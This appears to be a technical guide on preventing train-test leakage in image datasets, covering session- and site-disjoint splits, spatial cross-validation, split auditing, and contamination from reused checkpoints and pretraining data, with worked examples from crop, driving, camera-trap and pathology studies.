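Training on either of the 16% blocks would expose the model to the held-out hospitals or the held-out scanners, so the developers can't train on about a third of the data. They can still use those blocks as extra test sets, one for new hospitals with familiar scanners and one for new scanners in familiar hospitals. Real collections are rarely so balanced. If each hospital has its own scanner model, a test on new hospitals is also a test on new scanners, and the developers can't tell which change caused a drop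 in performance.

### Farms, dates and coverage

Kang compared several holdout units on the larger of the two Korean crop datasets, from the government portal AI Hub. It has 274,000 images taken on 24 farms between August and November 2023. A session is one farm on one day, so sessions are nested in both farms and dates, while farms and dates are crossed. Kang wanted to know whether adding the soil and air readings to the photographs helps a model on new data, so the split had to prevent the model from using the readings to recognize sessions it had trained on.

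For each way of splitting, Kang calculated the leak rate and coverage. The leak rate is the share of test images whose exact set of readings also occurs in training, and coverage is the share whose combination of crop, plant part and disease class also occurs in training.

| Unit held out | Leak rate | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image (random split) | 99.3% | not reported |
| Photo date | 7.2% | 100% |
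| Pair of farm and photo date | 7.7% | 100% |
| Farm | 0% | 72.6% |

The date split still leaks a little because the dataset attaches readings from one day to a photograph from another for 9.3% of the images. Splitting by pairs of farm and date can put the same date in both the training and test sets, for example when a model trains on farm A's images from 3 October and the test includes farm B's from the same day. Kang preferred the split by date for this reason.

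A model can hardly recognise a disease on a crop and plant part that are missing from its training images. Low coverage therefore makes the test harder than deployment will be if the developers plan to train the final model on all the farms.

The formula for session-mates also gives the loss of coverage, with farms in place of images. If a combination occurs on $k$ farms and $t$ is the share of farms in the test set, a test image's combination also occurs on some training farm with probability $1 - t^{\,k-1}$, which is zero for a combination that occurs on one farm. Larger units reduce leakage because they include more of what the images have in common, but there are fewer of them, so more combinations occur in only one or two units. A farm-disjoint split never covers combinations that occur on a single farm, so in the AI Hub data these can account for at most about 27% of the images.

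Kang required at least 80% coverage, which ruled out holding out farms. The 80% is arbitrary, but any threshold above 72.6% leads to the same choice. Kang still trained an image-only network on 40,000 of the images under three of the splits. Its macro-F1 was 0.823 on the random split, 0.762 on new dates and 0.323 on new farms. The last figure is nearly impossible to interpret because the farms in that test had only 35.1% coverage. Some of the drop must come from unfamiliar combinations, and the rest from the farms themselves. Scoring only the covered images would separate the two but leave a smaller test set.

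The date split's 7.2% leak rate counts only shared sensor readings. Nearly all the test photographs may still come from farms the model has seen, with the same greenhouses and plants in the background. The score of 0.762 is therefore evidence of how well the model works on familiar farms on new days. A grower who wants to use the model on a new farm needs the farm-disjoint score, which this dataset can't supply reliably.

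The choice of unit also affected what Kang could conclude about the readings. Adding them raised macro-F1 by 0.0084 (95% confidence interval 0.0028 to 0.0140) on the random split, with the full training schedule of the earlier fusion study. On new dates the gain was 0.0037 (−0.0041 to 0.0115), so it may be zero.

Splitting by date can leave too little usable test data. For the smaller crop dataset, Kang also tried testing on each calendar month after training on the months before it. This split matches deployment most closely, because a deployed model always processes images taken after its training data. Only one month had test images with at least two disease labels that also occurred in the earlier months, and it had 35 such images.

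### Driving data: whole drives, shared streets

Makers of driving datasets usually put each drive entirely in one split, so that consecutive video frames stay together. But cars return to the same streets on different drives. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, consists of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore that cover only about 5 square kilometres. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) reports that 85.5% of nuScenes test images were recorded within 5 metres of a training image. The share was 41.9% for Argoverse 2, a similar dataset from six American cities. For validation images, the shares were 79.4% for nuScenes and 45.0% for Argoverse 2.

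The overlap matters most for online mapping, in which a model uses the car's sensors to draw the surrounding lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, so that the car doesn't need a stored map. A model that recognises a street from its buildings and recalls its layout from training is in effect using a stored map, which won't help on a new street.

Lilja and colleagues made new splits that hold out whole streets within the same cities, and others that hold out whole cities. The table shows the mean average precision (mAP) of one camera-based model, MapTRv2. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the model draws more map elements close to their true position, with tolerances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

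| Unit held out | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive (original split) | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Street, in familiar cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| City (mean over several choices of city) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, nearly all the drop in performance comes from moving to new streets, and moving to a new city adds only about five points. On Argoverse 2, each move lowers performance by about ten points. The researchers think nuScenes is too small to train these models, which would explain why performance had little further to fall in a new city.

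The test images differ between rows, so some of the drop could come from harder streets. But Lilja and colleagues have other evidence that the models memorise the streets. They trained MapTRv2 on about four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the split by street, so extra views of a street help little unless that street is also in the test set. In one example, a model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that no camera could see.

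Sharing streets between the training and test sets also misled researchers about design choices. Teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an additional task appeared to help on the original nuScenes split but gave no significant improvement on the new one. However, complete models ranked in largely the same order on both splits.

How much overlap remains after a new split depends on what counts as the same place. *StreamMapNet* (2023) counts everything within 30 metres of the car as visited, and finds that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2 also occurs in training. A revised nuScenes split from earlier researchers reduced the overlap to 11%. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead counts validation images within 5 metres of a training image, and reports an overlap of only 2.1% for the nuScenes split used for StreamMapNet and 0.9% for Lilja's split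 by street. The 5-metre count is lenient for this task because the models usually map an area of 60 by 30 metres, so from two cars 10 metres apart they have to map mostly the same road.

A larger mapped area makes the problem worse. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) describes a model that also receives an aerial photograph of the car's surroundings, and this photograph is the same in training and validation wherever the streets overlap. On the original nuScenes split, the score gap between familiar and unfamiliar places was modest when the model mapped 60 by 30 metres and substantially larger at 100 by 50 metres.

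The original split may still be reasonable for detecting cars and pedestrians, because they move on between drives. *Polymap* (2025) claims that shared streets have no effect on object detection or tracking. Zheng and colleagues, who use the original split for detection and a split by street for mapping, more cautiously call the overlap less problematic for detection. Their position is easier to defend, because streets give a detector clues about where vehicles usually stand, and Lilja and colleagues cite earlier work that found geographic overlap to be an issue in 3D object detection too. Developers who use one dataset for both detection and mapping may need two splits.

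### A ranked split for chimpanzees with leprosy

Developers who can't hold out every factor completely can decide which matters most. Murray, Bowland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees*, using 303 camera-trap videos from Cantanhez National Park in Guinea-Bissau. The videos come from 48 camera locations and contain 953 tracks, each following one animal through one video. A chimpanzee walks past many cameras, so individuals and cameras are crossed. A model could use either to predict leprosy, for example if most of the sick animals it trained on lived near one camera.

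The researchers applied three rules in order of priority:

1. All tracks of four named chimpanzees go into the test set. One of them, Tasha, developed visible leprosy during the study, so the test includes her before and after.
2. All tracks from two camera locations, a mango orchard and a forest spot, go into the test set.
3. The remaining videos go whole into training, validation or test, in such a way that each set has a similar share of videos with sick animals.

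Tasha is a clever inclusion because she appears in two disease states, so a model can't get both right by responding to her general appearance. She is also the only one of the four held-out chimpanzees who ever has visible leprosy, so the test of whether the model recognises the disease in an unfamiliar animal depends, by design, on one individual.

Any test video chosen by the third rule can show an animal and a camera that also occur in training, so the overall score is an average over new animals, new cameras and cases in which neither is new. Murray and colleagues report no separate scores for these groups in their main text. They say that a random split would inflate the results, but don't compare their split with one.

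The first rule is also hard to enforce beyond the named animals. More than a third of the tracks (341) show infants, sub-adults or chimpanzees that nobody could identify, and any of these animals could appear on both sides of the split. Four camera stations have paired cameras that film the same path from two sides. The rules as written would allow one film of a passing chimpanzee into training and the other into the test set, much like the two carts at Tsukuba.

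The best method found 15 of the 17 tracks with leprosy in the test set and raised no false alarms on the other 239. One more miss would lower the detection rate by about six percentage points, and the researchers call close comparisons between methods statistically fragile.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about whether holding out whole groups can make a test too hard. They measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a limited number of plots, then train a model to predict it across a whole map. Nearby plots are similar, so a random split tests the model on plots whose neighbours were in the training set.

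Roberts and colleagues (2017), whose recommendations are cited by both Kang and Lilja and colleagues, advise holding out whole blocks of related observations, partly because ignoring the dependence between observations favours models that are too complex. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) describes the usual method, in which researchers divide the map into squares, typically as wide as the distance over which measurements remain correlated, and keep all the samples in a square together. This only partly separates the samples, since two plots on either side of a border can still be close together.

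In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that holding out spatial blocks can overstate a map's error. Suppose a forest service has plots spread evenly over a country, so that every point on the map is within 5 kilometres of a plot. If researchers hold out blocks 50 kilometres wide, most test plots are much further than that from any training plot. The model is then tested on harder predictions than the map requires, and the estimated error is too large. Wadoux and colleagues recommend probability sampling, which means choosing test locations at random, with known probabilities, from the whole mapped area. The accuracy at these locations gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, with no need to adjust for similarity between neighbouring locations.

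By the matching principle, the two camps are mostly answering different questions. Blocks suit a model that will be used in a region without any samples, and a probability sample suits a map of the region it was drawn from. But ecologists often can't afford a probability sample or can't reach the places it selects. Their existing plots tend to cluster near roads and research stations, so some of the map is close to a plot and much of it is far away. Random splits then make the test too easy, and blocks may make it too hard.

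Later methods try to make the test exactly as hard as the map. For each point on the map, take the distance to the nearest sample, and let $G(r)$ be the share of points for which this distance is at most $r$. Then let $\hat{G}(r)$ be the same share for the held-out samples, measured to the nearest sample that is still in training. Random splitting of clustered plots makes $\hat{G}$ too large at short distances, because almost every held-out plot has a close neighbour in training. The aim is to choose the split so that

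$$\hat{G}(r) \approx G(r) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

*A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) explains two versions. Nearest neighbour distance matching holds out one sample at a time and removes its neighbours from training only as far as the mismatch between the two curves requires. A variant called kNNDM divides the samples into a few groups and holds out one group at a time. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) gives an example with a map of South America, where random splitting gave much better scores than kNNDM because much of the continent is further from the samples than a random split implies.

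Matching distances has not settled the dispute. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, tried other corrections, including one that gives less weight to samples from densely sampled areas, but none worked in every situation. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) proposes another weighting method to make cross-validation resemble the conditions of use. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report that researchers agree an independent probability sample is best, but still disagree on what to do without one.

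Image developers have no obvious equivalent of distance for measuring how far a new hospital is from the ones in the training data. They can still define rough steps away from the training data, as Lilja and colleagues did with new streets and new cities, and weight the score for each step by how often they expect to encounter it. If a company expected 70% of its driving to be on new streets in familiar cities and 30% in new cities, MapTRv2's weighted average score on Argoverse 2 would be about 52, against 65 on the original split. This average depends on the company's forecast of where its cars will go. If half of the driving turned out to be in new cities, it would be about 50.

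## How to build and audit a session-disjoint split

After choosing which unit to hold out, developers have to work out which images belong to each unit and divide the units so that every set is usable. The steps below are for sessions but work the same way for sites.

1. Recover a session label for every image from metadata, file names and timestamps, and a site label if possible.
2. Count the images of each class in each session.
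3. Assign whole sessions to training, validation and test, within limits on size and class balance.
4. Set aside some images from the training sessions as well, so that there are validation and test sets for both seen and unseen sessions.
5. Search the result for images that are still linked across the sets.
6. Freeze the split, and record which models have trained on which images.

### Recovering the sessions

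The best sources for identifying sessions are the records stored with each image, such as the camera's serial number, the capture time, or a hospital's patient and scanner numbers. If only the camera and capture time are available, developers can sort each camera's images by time and start a new session wherever the gap between two images exceeds some limit. This works well for an agronomist who photographs a field for an hour every fortnight. A camera trap that runs day and night leaves no natural gaps, so any session boundary is arbitrary, but splitting by calendar day is reasonable.

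File names can help identify sessions when the metadata are gone. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes an archive of 48,364 British camera-trap images from a decade of projects. The developer renamed each file to a hash of its contents (a code calculated from its bytes), so exact copies became one file. The original names contained usable identifiers for 18,556 images, or 38%. Some had a code for the event that triggered the camera. Others had a memory card number with a frame counter, which the developer divided into blocks of ten frames, or a camera code with a time, divided into ten-minute periods.

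Fixed time blocks are simple, but they can separate images that belong together. If a block ends at 10:10:00, photographs taken at 10:09:58 and 10:10:01 fall into different blocks even if they show the same animal. A rule based on the time gaps between photographs would keep them together.

For the other 62% of the archive, the developer had only the pictures to go by, and compared every pair of images in two ways. In one, a neural network turns image $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, called an embedding, and two images that look alike to the network have a cosine similarity close to 1. In the other, a 64-bit code $h_i$ records the coarse pattern of light and dark in the image, and the Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the bits on which two codes differ. The developer linked two images if they shared an identifier from the file names or if

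$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\ge 0.92 \quad\text{or}\quad \big[d_H(h_i,h_j)\le 2 \ \text{ and }\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\ge 0.80\big].$$

If image A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group, even if A and C look different. A few false links could therefore merge many unrelated images into one very large group. Dark or overexposed frames have so little detail that their codes match by accident, so a match between codes needs support from the embeddings.

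This produced 27,357 groups, of which 24,321 contain a single image. The method therefore treats half of the archive as unrelated to any other image, which can hardly be true of cameras that photograph the same spot for months. It mostly groups bursts and near-copies, which are much smaller than sessions. This keeps copies from landing on both sides of the split, but a model can still recognise places it saw in training.

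### Counting classes by session

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, recommend that any study with data from several hospitals report how the outcome of interest varies between them. Similarly, counting each class by session before the split shows which classes will be hard to divide.

Suppose an agronomist has 1,000 photographs of wheat leaves from 12 sessions at four farms, A to D. She wants about 60% of them for training and 20% each for validation and testing. The last two columns of the table show one split that keeps each session whole and one that keeps each farm whole.

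| Session | Healthy | Mildew | Rust | Session-disjoint | Site-disjoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 60 | 20 | 0 | validation | training |
| A2 | 40 | 40 | 0 | training | training |
| A3 | 100 | 20 | 0 | training | training |
| B1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | test | test |
| B2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | test | test |
| B3 | 70 | 10 | 0 | training | test |
| C1 | 20 | 60 | 0 | training | validation |
| C2 | 80 | 20 | 0 | training | validation |
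| C3 | 40 | 20 | 0 | training | validation |
| D1 | 30 | 0 | 50 | training | training |
| D2 | 50 | 20 | 10 | test | training |
| D3 | 70 | 30 | 20 | validation | training |
| All | 640 | 280 | 80 | | |

A perfectly balanced test set would have 128 healthy leaves, 56 with mildew and 16 with rust. The session-disjoint test set has 130, 60 and 10, and the validation set has 130, 50 and 20, so both are well balanced. The test sessions come from farms B and D, and the model trains on other sessions from both farms. The test score therefore measures performance on new days at farms in the training data, and the score for rust depends on ten photographs from a single session.

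The site-disjoint split tests on farm B, which has 150 healthy leaves, 50 with mildew, and none with rust, because rust occurs only at farm D. The test can measure how often the model wrongly reports rust on a new farm, but not how often it misses rust there. Moving farm D to the test set would not help, because the model would then have no rust to train on. No assignment of these farms can therefore measure how well a model trained on rust detects it on a new farm. The agronomist can photograph rust at a second farm, or merge mildew and rust into one "diseased" class. She can also report the rust score from the session-disjoint test, provided she states that the training set includes other photos from farm D.

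A rule that sends rare classes to the test set can distort a comparison of models. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of drone photographs of power-line parts, in which every combination of part and defect with fewer than five examples went into the test set. As a result, peeling paint had four test images and no training images. The image classifiers, which can only learn a class from examples, recognised none of the four. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, recognised three, using a prompt that listed the possible answers and included a decision tree for choosing among them.

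The score was macro recall (also called balanced accuracy) over seven classes, so three photographs of peeling paint added 10.7 points to Qwen's score. Qwen's lead over ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers, was 8.0 points.

### Three ways to assign groups

With 12 sessions and three sets there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible assignments, and a computer can check them all. Checking every assignment is impossible with a few hundred sessions, so developers need a method that finds a good one without doing so.

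**Greedy stratified grouping** assigns one group at a time and never moves a group once it is placed. For the British wildlife archive, the developer wanted 80% of the images in training and 10% each in validation and test. The procedure started with the rarest species, while the held-out sets still had room for them. Within each species, it assigned groups from smallest to largest, first to validation until that set had 10% of the species' images, then to test until it also had 10%, and the rest to training. A cap of 15% above the target size kept a single large group from distorting a set.

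The method optimises the species shares in the held-out sets, giving priority to rare species, and works well with thousands of tiny groups. But if a species occurred in only one group, the rule as described would put that group in validation, unless it exceeded the cap, and leave no images of the species for training. A species with two small groups would have one in validation and one in test, again with none for training. Developers who apply the method to sessions or sites should first reserve one group of every class for training.

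**Preserved-site cross-validation** treats the assignment as a single optimisation problem. Howard and colleagues developed it for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data from hundreds of institutions. Like ordinary cross-validation, it divides the patients into $k$ parts, called folds, but it keeps all patients from the same hospital in one fold.

Let $m_{s,c}$ be 1 if hospital $s$ is in fold $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $n_{s,f}$ be the number of patients from hospital $s$ in class $f$, such as "has the mutation". The best assignment minimises

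$$\sum_{f,\,c}\left(\sum_s m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_s n_{s,f}\right)^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c m_{s,c}=1\ \text{ for every hospital } s.$$

The first sum in the brackets is the number of patients of class $f$ in fold $c$, and the second term is the fold's fair share of them. The constraint keeps each hospital in exactly one fold. The problem minimises squared differences, so it is a quadratic programme, which commercial software can solve.

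There are three ways to divide the agronomist's four farms into two folds of two:

| Folds | Healthy | Mildew | Rust | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C, D | 1,800 | 200 | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| A, D and B, C | 1,800 | 200 | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| A, C and B, D | 800 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 7,200 |

Rust adds 3,200 to every row. If all $T$ images of a class come from one site, the class contributes $T^2(1-1/k)$ whichever fold that site is in. This contribution therefore doesn't affect where the programme puts the class, and the programme gives no warning that one fold has all of it. The model is then tested on a class it never saw in training if that fold is the test set, and isn't tested on the class at all if another fold is.

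The error also depends on absolute counts. Missing the fair share of 320 healthy leaves by 30 adds 900 to the error, but missing the fair share of 40 rust leaves by 10 adds only 100, even though the second miss is proportionally much larger. The method therefore favours common classes, unlike the greedy method, which favours rare ones. Dividing each class's error by $T^2$ would make the classes comparable.

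Howard and colleagues applied the method with three folds to 58 features of six types of cancer, such as tumour grade, mutations and survival. For 32 features, the folds were as well balanced as in ordinary cross-validation. Seven features had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed. For microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some of these tumours, one fold had more than three quarters of the patients because a single organisation had supplied most of those with a known status.

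Keeping each hospital's slides together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for predicting patients' genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, or about chance. Ancestry differs between hospitals because they serve different populations, and a network can identify the hospital from a slide almost perfectly. Features that pathologists can see under a microscope were much less affected. For example, the prediction of tumour grade in head and neck cancer did not change.

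Some of the drop may come from less varied training data, an effect that Howard and colleagues did not separate from leakage. Scores for several rare mutations fell below 0.5, which means the network ranked patients worse than random guessing would. For *PIK3R1* in one type of lung cancer, the score fell from 0.614 to 0.386. With so few positive patients, this could be chance, or the network may have learned a hospital cue that is misleading elsewhere.

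**Structure-Aware Stratified Partitioning** is for collections whose session labels are missing or incomplete. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, treat all images with the same session label as one indivisible unit, or each image as its own unit if there are no labels. They average the embeddings of each unit's images and link units whose averages have a similarity above a threshold. Each connected set of units becomes a cluster that must stay in one fold. An optimiser assigns the large clusters to folds so that the class proportions stay close to those of the whole collection. Small clusters then fill the remaining space. According to the paper, this step also corrects any remaining imbalance, but the published algorithm gives each small cluster to the fold with the most room.

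The paper gives no rule for a class that occurs in only one cluster. Since clusters are indivisible, the class must fall in one fold, as in the quadratic programme. This may happen more often than in the quadratic programme, because linking similar sessions makes the units larger. Merging by appearance can also change what the test measures. If all night images form one cluster, the split holds out all of them together, whichever sessions they come from.

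Patil and colleagues compared their split with a random one on three collections: wheat heads, drone videos of cities (VisDrone) and microscope images of blood cells (BCCD). They trained the same small detector each time and measured its mAP, for boxes around objects rather than map elements, on validation images from the split and on a separate test set.

| Data | Random split: validation | Random split: test | Structure-aware split: validation | Structure-aware split: test |
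| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat heads | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| VisDrone | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

The new split makes the validation score a much better predictor of the test score. On VisDrone, the validation score now overestimates the test score by 1.4 points, down from 8.9. The detector improves by only 0.1 to 1.9 points, and without repeated runs this could be noise. On wheat, the validation score is still 7.5 points too high. The wheat test images came from Asia and the validation images from elsewhere, so re-splitting the remaining images can't reproduce that change of continent.

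### Sets for seen and unseen sessions

To measure how much a model's score drops on new sessions, developers also need its score on test images from the training sessions. They need two validation sets as well, one from the training sessions and one from new sessions. If they choose settings on images from the training sessions, they will tend to favour models that rely on features specific to those sessions.

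For her session-disjoint split, the agronomist could set aside a random tenth of each training session for a seen-session validation set and another tenth for a seen-session test set. Each set would have 60 photographs, leaving 480 for training. If she takes bursts of nearly identical photographs, she should keep each burst in one set. Otherwise the seen-session score would partly measure how well the model matches near-copies.

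Koh and colleagues built the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, called iWildCam, in this way, but with cameras as the main unit. They first dealt the 323 cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set and 48 for the OOD test set. Then they divided the images from the 243 training cameras by date among training, in-distribution (ID) validation and ID test sets:

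| Set | Cameras | Dates | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 243 | | 129,809 |
| ID validation | from the training cameras | different from training | 7,314 |
| ID test | from the training cameras | different from training | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 new ones | any | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new ones | any | 42,791 |

Dividing the dates first would have put the same cameras in several sets and left no new cameras for the OOD sets.

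The plan needed repairs because some cameras had too few dates to supply all three sets and some classes were missing. If a camera appears in the ID test set but not in training, developers can move all its images to training or discard them. Otherwise, the score for familiar locations would include a new one. If training lacks a class, they can move some of its groups to training or drop the class from the test. Dropping it makes the test easier than deployment, where unfamiliar species will still appear.

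In iWildCam, the ID images come from new days at familiar cameras. If a session is one day, these images are from unseen sessions, so the difference between the ID and OOD scores measures the drop in score from moving to a new site. The agronomist's two test sets measure the drop from a new session on a familiar farm. A dataset with enough sites and sessions can have three test sets, covering seen sessions, new sessions at seen sites, and new sites.

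### Auditing the split

An audit should look for links that the construction missed, so it has to use some information that the construction did not. Otherwise it mostly confirms that the splitting program ran correctly.

The audit of the British wildlife split found no near-copies. This result was guaranteed unless the program had an error, because the construction had already put every pair of images with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more into the same group. The result is therefore not evidence that 0.92 was low enough to catch all the near-copies. Patil and colleagues report that their split reduced leakage, the share of validation images with a similarity above 0.95 to a training image, by 98.5%. They used the same kind of embeddings to form the clusters, so part of the reduction follows from how they built the split.

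For the wildlife split, the more informative result is that 16–18% of held-out images share a camera framing with a training image. These images come from sites in the training set, and some may come from the same sessions. The true share from training cameras is probably higher, since matches may be missed when a camera has moved slightly or the season has changed. The finished model had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on crops from the held-out images and about 0.85 on images from a separate citizen-science project. The two scores are not directly comparable because the second also includes mistakes by the detector that finds the animals, but a score as high as 0.991 suggests that the split tested mostly places the model had seen in training.

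Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of a split that passed its own checks but still had overlap between the training and test sets. They grouped images by a "parent" identifier from the file names. Their program then verified that no parent appeared in more than one set and that no image in one set had the same perceptual hash (a code like $h_i$) as an image in another. A later audit, using a key for the source photograph, found that 97.7% of the test items in one task and 99.6% in another shared a photograph with at least one training item. The parent identifier did not consistently identify the original photograph, so the check on parents could not detect this overlap.

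A useful audit therefore has several parts:

- Calculate the leak rate for every available unit, including units that the split was not meant to separate, such as cameras, sites and dates.
- Look at the most similar pairs of images across the sets by eye, and lower the similarity threshold until the pairs are plainly unrelated.
- Check a sample of session labels against an independent record, such as a field notebook or a hospital's scan log.
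- Compare the class counts in each set with the table of classes by session.

When the audit finds a link between training and test, the simplest repair is to move the whole group to training. The wildlife project adopted this rule for any new image that might connect two existing groups in different sets, though none did. Moving images from training to test is riskier, because any model that already trained on them has an unfair advantage.

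### Freezing the split

After the audit, developers should publish or archive the list of images in each set and stop changing it. If they redraw the split after seeing scores, they can choose a test set that suits their model, even unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues store hashes of the split files, scripts and prompts in a manifest so that anyone can verify that two experiments used the same split.

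A frozen split can still take in new data. In the last update of the wildlife archive, 26,864 groups kept their existing assignments and the greedy procedure assigned only the 493 new ones. If new groups enlarge the test set, scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable, so developers should number each version of the split and report that number with the score.

### Leakage through the model's own history

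Even a perfect split is not enough if the model trained on the test images before the split was made. This can happen when developers reuse a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own work. They had trained models on a split with 70% of items for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Later they made stricter splits of the same data, but evaluated the old checkpoints on two of them. An audit showed that these checkpoints had been trained on about 70% of the new test items, as expected by chance, since the old training set contained 70% of all items.

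With the old checkpoints, Qwen3-VL-8B had seemed to beat ResNet-50 on both of these splits. The researchers retrained the two models from their original starting points, and the lead disappeared:

| Kept whole | Qwen3-VL-8B | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Photograph | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| Tower | 0.765 | 0.685 |

The scores are macro recall over six classes. The differences in the first two rows are within the margin of error. This kind of leakage may not cancel out when models are compared, because some models memorise more than others. The tower models had trained on the tower split from the start. Qwen's lead on that split was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and it reversed in two of three runs on a new split with more test towers.

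Developers can prevent this by storing the hashes of each checkpoint's training images with the checkpoint and comparing them with the test set before each evaluation. The wildlife project made a similar comparison between its archive and a test set of 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project that had collected its images separately. Of these test images, 1,039 were byte-for-byte identical to images in the archive, and 954 of those matched training images. The duplicates came from 25 of the 51 contributors to the test set.

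The developer removed every sequence with such an image and also reported scores for the 26 contributors with no detected overlap, who supplied only 1,850 images. Byte hashes also miss photographs that were resized or saved again, so even this subset may contain some overlap.

Using test images to choose part of a system also makes the test less independent. The wildlife developer chose the animal detector partly because it found 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb images, against 84% for the alternative. This choice involved no training on the images, but, as the developer acknowledges, they are no longer a fully independent test of the complete system.

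### Pretraining data

Developers usually start from an image model that someone else has trained on a much larger collection and adjust it to their own task. The wildlife classifier started from DeepFaune, which a consortium of more than 50 French partners had trained on European animals. DeepFaune itself started from DINOv2 or DINOv3, general-purpose image models trained on very large collections of unlabelled images.

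These collections may include the test images or others from the same sessions. If they do, the model has already been trained on images from the test sessions, even though a session-disjoint split keeps those sessions out of the developers' own training data. The score on unseen sessions would then be too high, and the measured drop in score on a new session too small.

The pretrained weights can matter more than the developers' own images. The wildlife project trained its classifier three times on all 42,719 crops and three times on a tenth of them, and the mean macro-F1 on the MammalWeb images was 0.839 and 0.838 respectively. The classifier's ability to recognise animals in new places therefore seems to come largely from the pretrained weights. The developers' own data mainly determine which species the model can name, and are the only data the developers can audit completely. *Standing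 on Open Shoulders* also cites research showing that many models described as open release their weights but withhold information about their training data.

The effect of contamination probably depends on what the pretraining data included. If a model was pretrained on a test photograph without a label, it may have learned features that suit the scene without learning the answer. If the photograph had a caption that named the defect or the species, the model may also have learned the answer. Pretraining on other photographs of the same place is a weaker form of contamination, and a search for copies of the test photographs would not find them.

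Public test sets are the most likely to end up in pretraining data, since anyone can collect them from the web. The MammalWeb images have an open licence, and Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from a public dataset. In their study, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points higher than InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model of the same size, on the main seven-class test, although both had the same additional training. Image resolution did not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues list the composition of the pretraining data among the causes they could not separate. The pretraining data could have included copies of the test photographs, but nothing in the study points to this specifically, and the models' design could explain the gap just as well.

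When the pretraining data are public, developers can search them for near-copies of the test images. When they are not, the most reliable safeguard is to test on photographs taken after the model's release. These cannot have been in its training data, although older photographs of the same farm or hospital may have been. A test set from new sessions is therefore free of training images for every existing model. Once its images are on the web, this is guaranteed only for models whose training data were collected before the images were posted. Developers who want to reuse a test set for years should therefore keep the images private, or add new sessions regularly and report the scores on those separately.

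## How to measure the drop that the shift causes

The agronomist now has an in-distribution (ID) score from seen sessions and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from new ones. The gap between them may not be due only to the change of session, because the two scores come from different photographs, and one set may be harder than the other.

### Harder sessions and unfamiliar sessions

Suppose a model finds 90% of the wheat heads on farms in its training data and 70% on a new farm, where the wheat grows so densely that the heads hide one another. A second model, trained on other photographs from the new farm, finds 78% of the heads in the same test photographs. So 12 points of the 20-point drop come from the dense wheat, which is difficult even for a model trained on it, and the other 8 come from training the first model on different farms.

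In general, let $S_{A\to B}$ be the score of a model that trains on images from $A$ and is tested on different images from $B$. Then

$$S_{\text{train}\to\text{train}} - S_{\text{train}\to\text{test}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{train}\to\text{train}} - S_{\text{test}\to\text{test}}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{test}\to\text{test}} - S_{\text{train}\to\text{test}}}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

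The performance gap between the old and new sessions is the drop that the shift causes plus the difference in difficulty between the sessions. Measuring the drop requires comparing two models on the same test images, which is why Koh and colleagues recommend holding the evaluation data fixed and changing only the training data. If the new sessions are easier, the difference in difficulty is negative, so the gap is smaller than the drop and can be zero even when the drop is large.

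Koh and colleagues found a case in which difficulty seemed to explain the whole drop. They trained models on records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups or locations did not help. The researchers suggest that the data for those groups and locations are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

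A grower who wants to know how well the model will work on a new farm needs only the OOD score. This distinction matters to developers who have to improve the model, because training images from more farms can reduce the drop the shift causes but won't make hidden wheat heads visible.

### Five ways to obtain the ID score

Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons for their benchmark, WILDS. They differ in where the ID score comes from.

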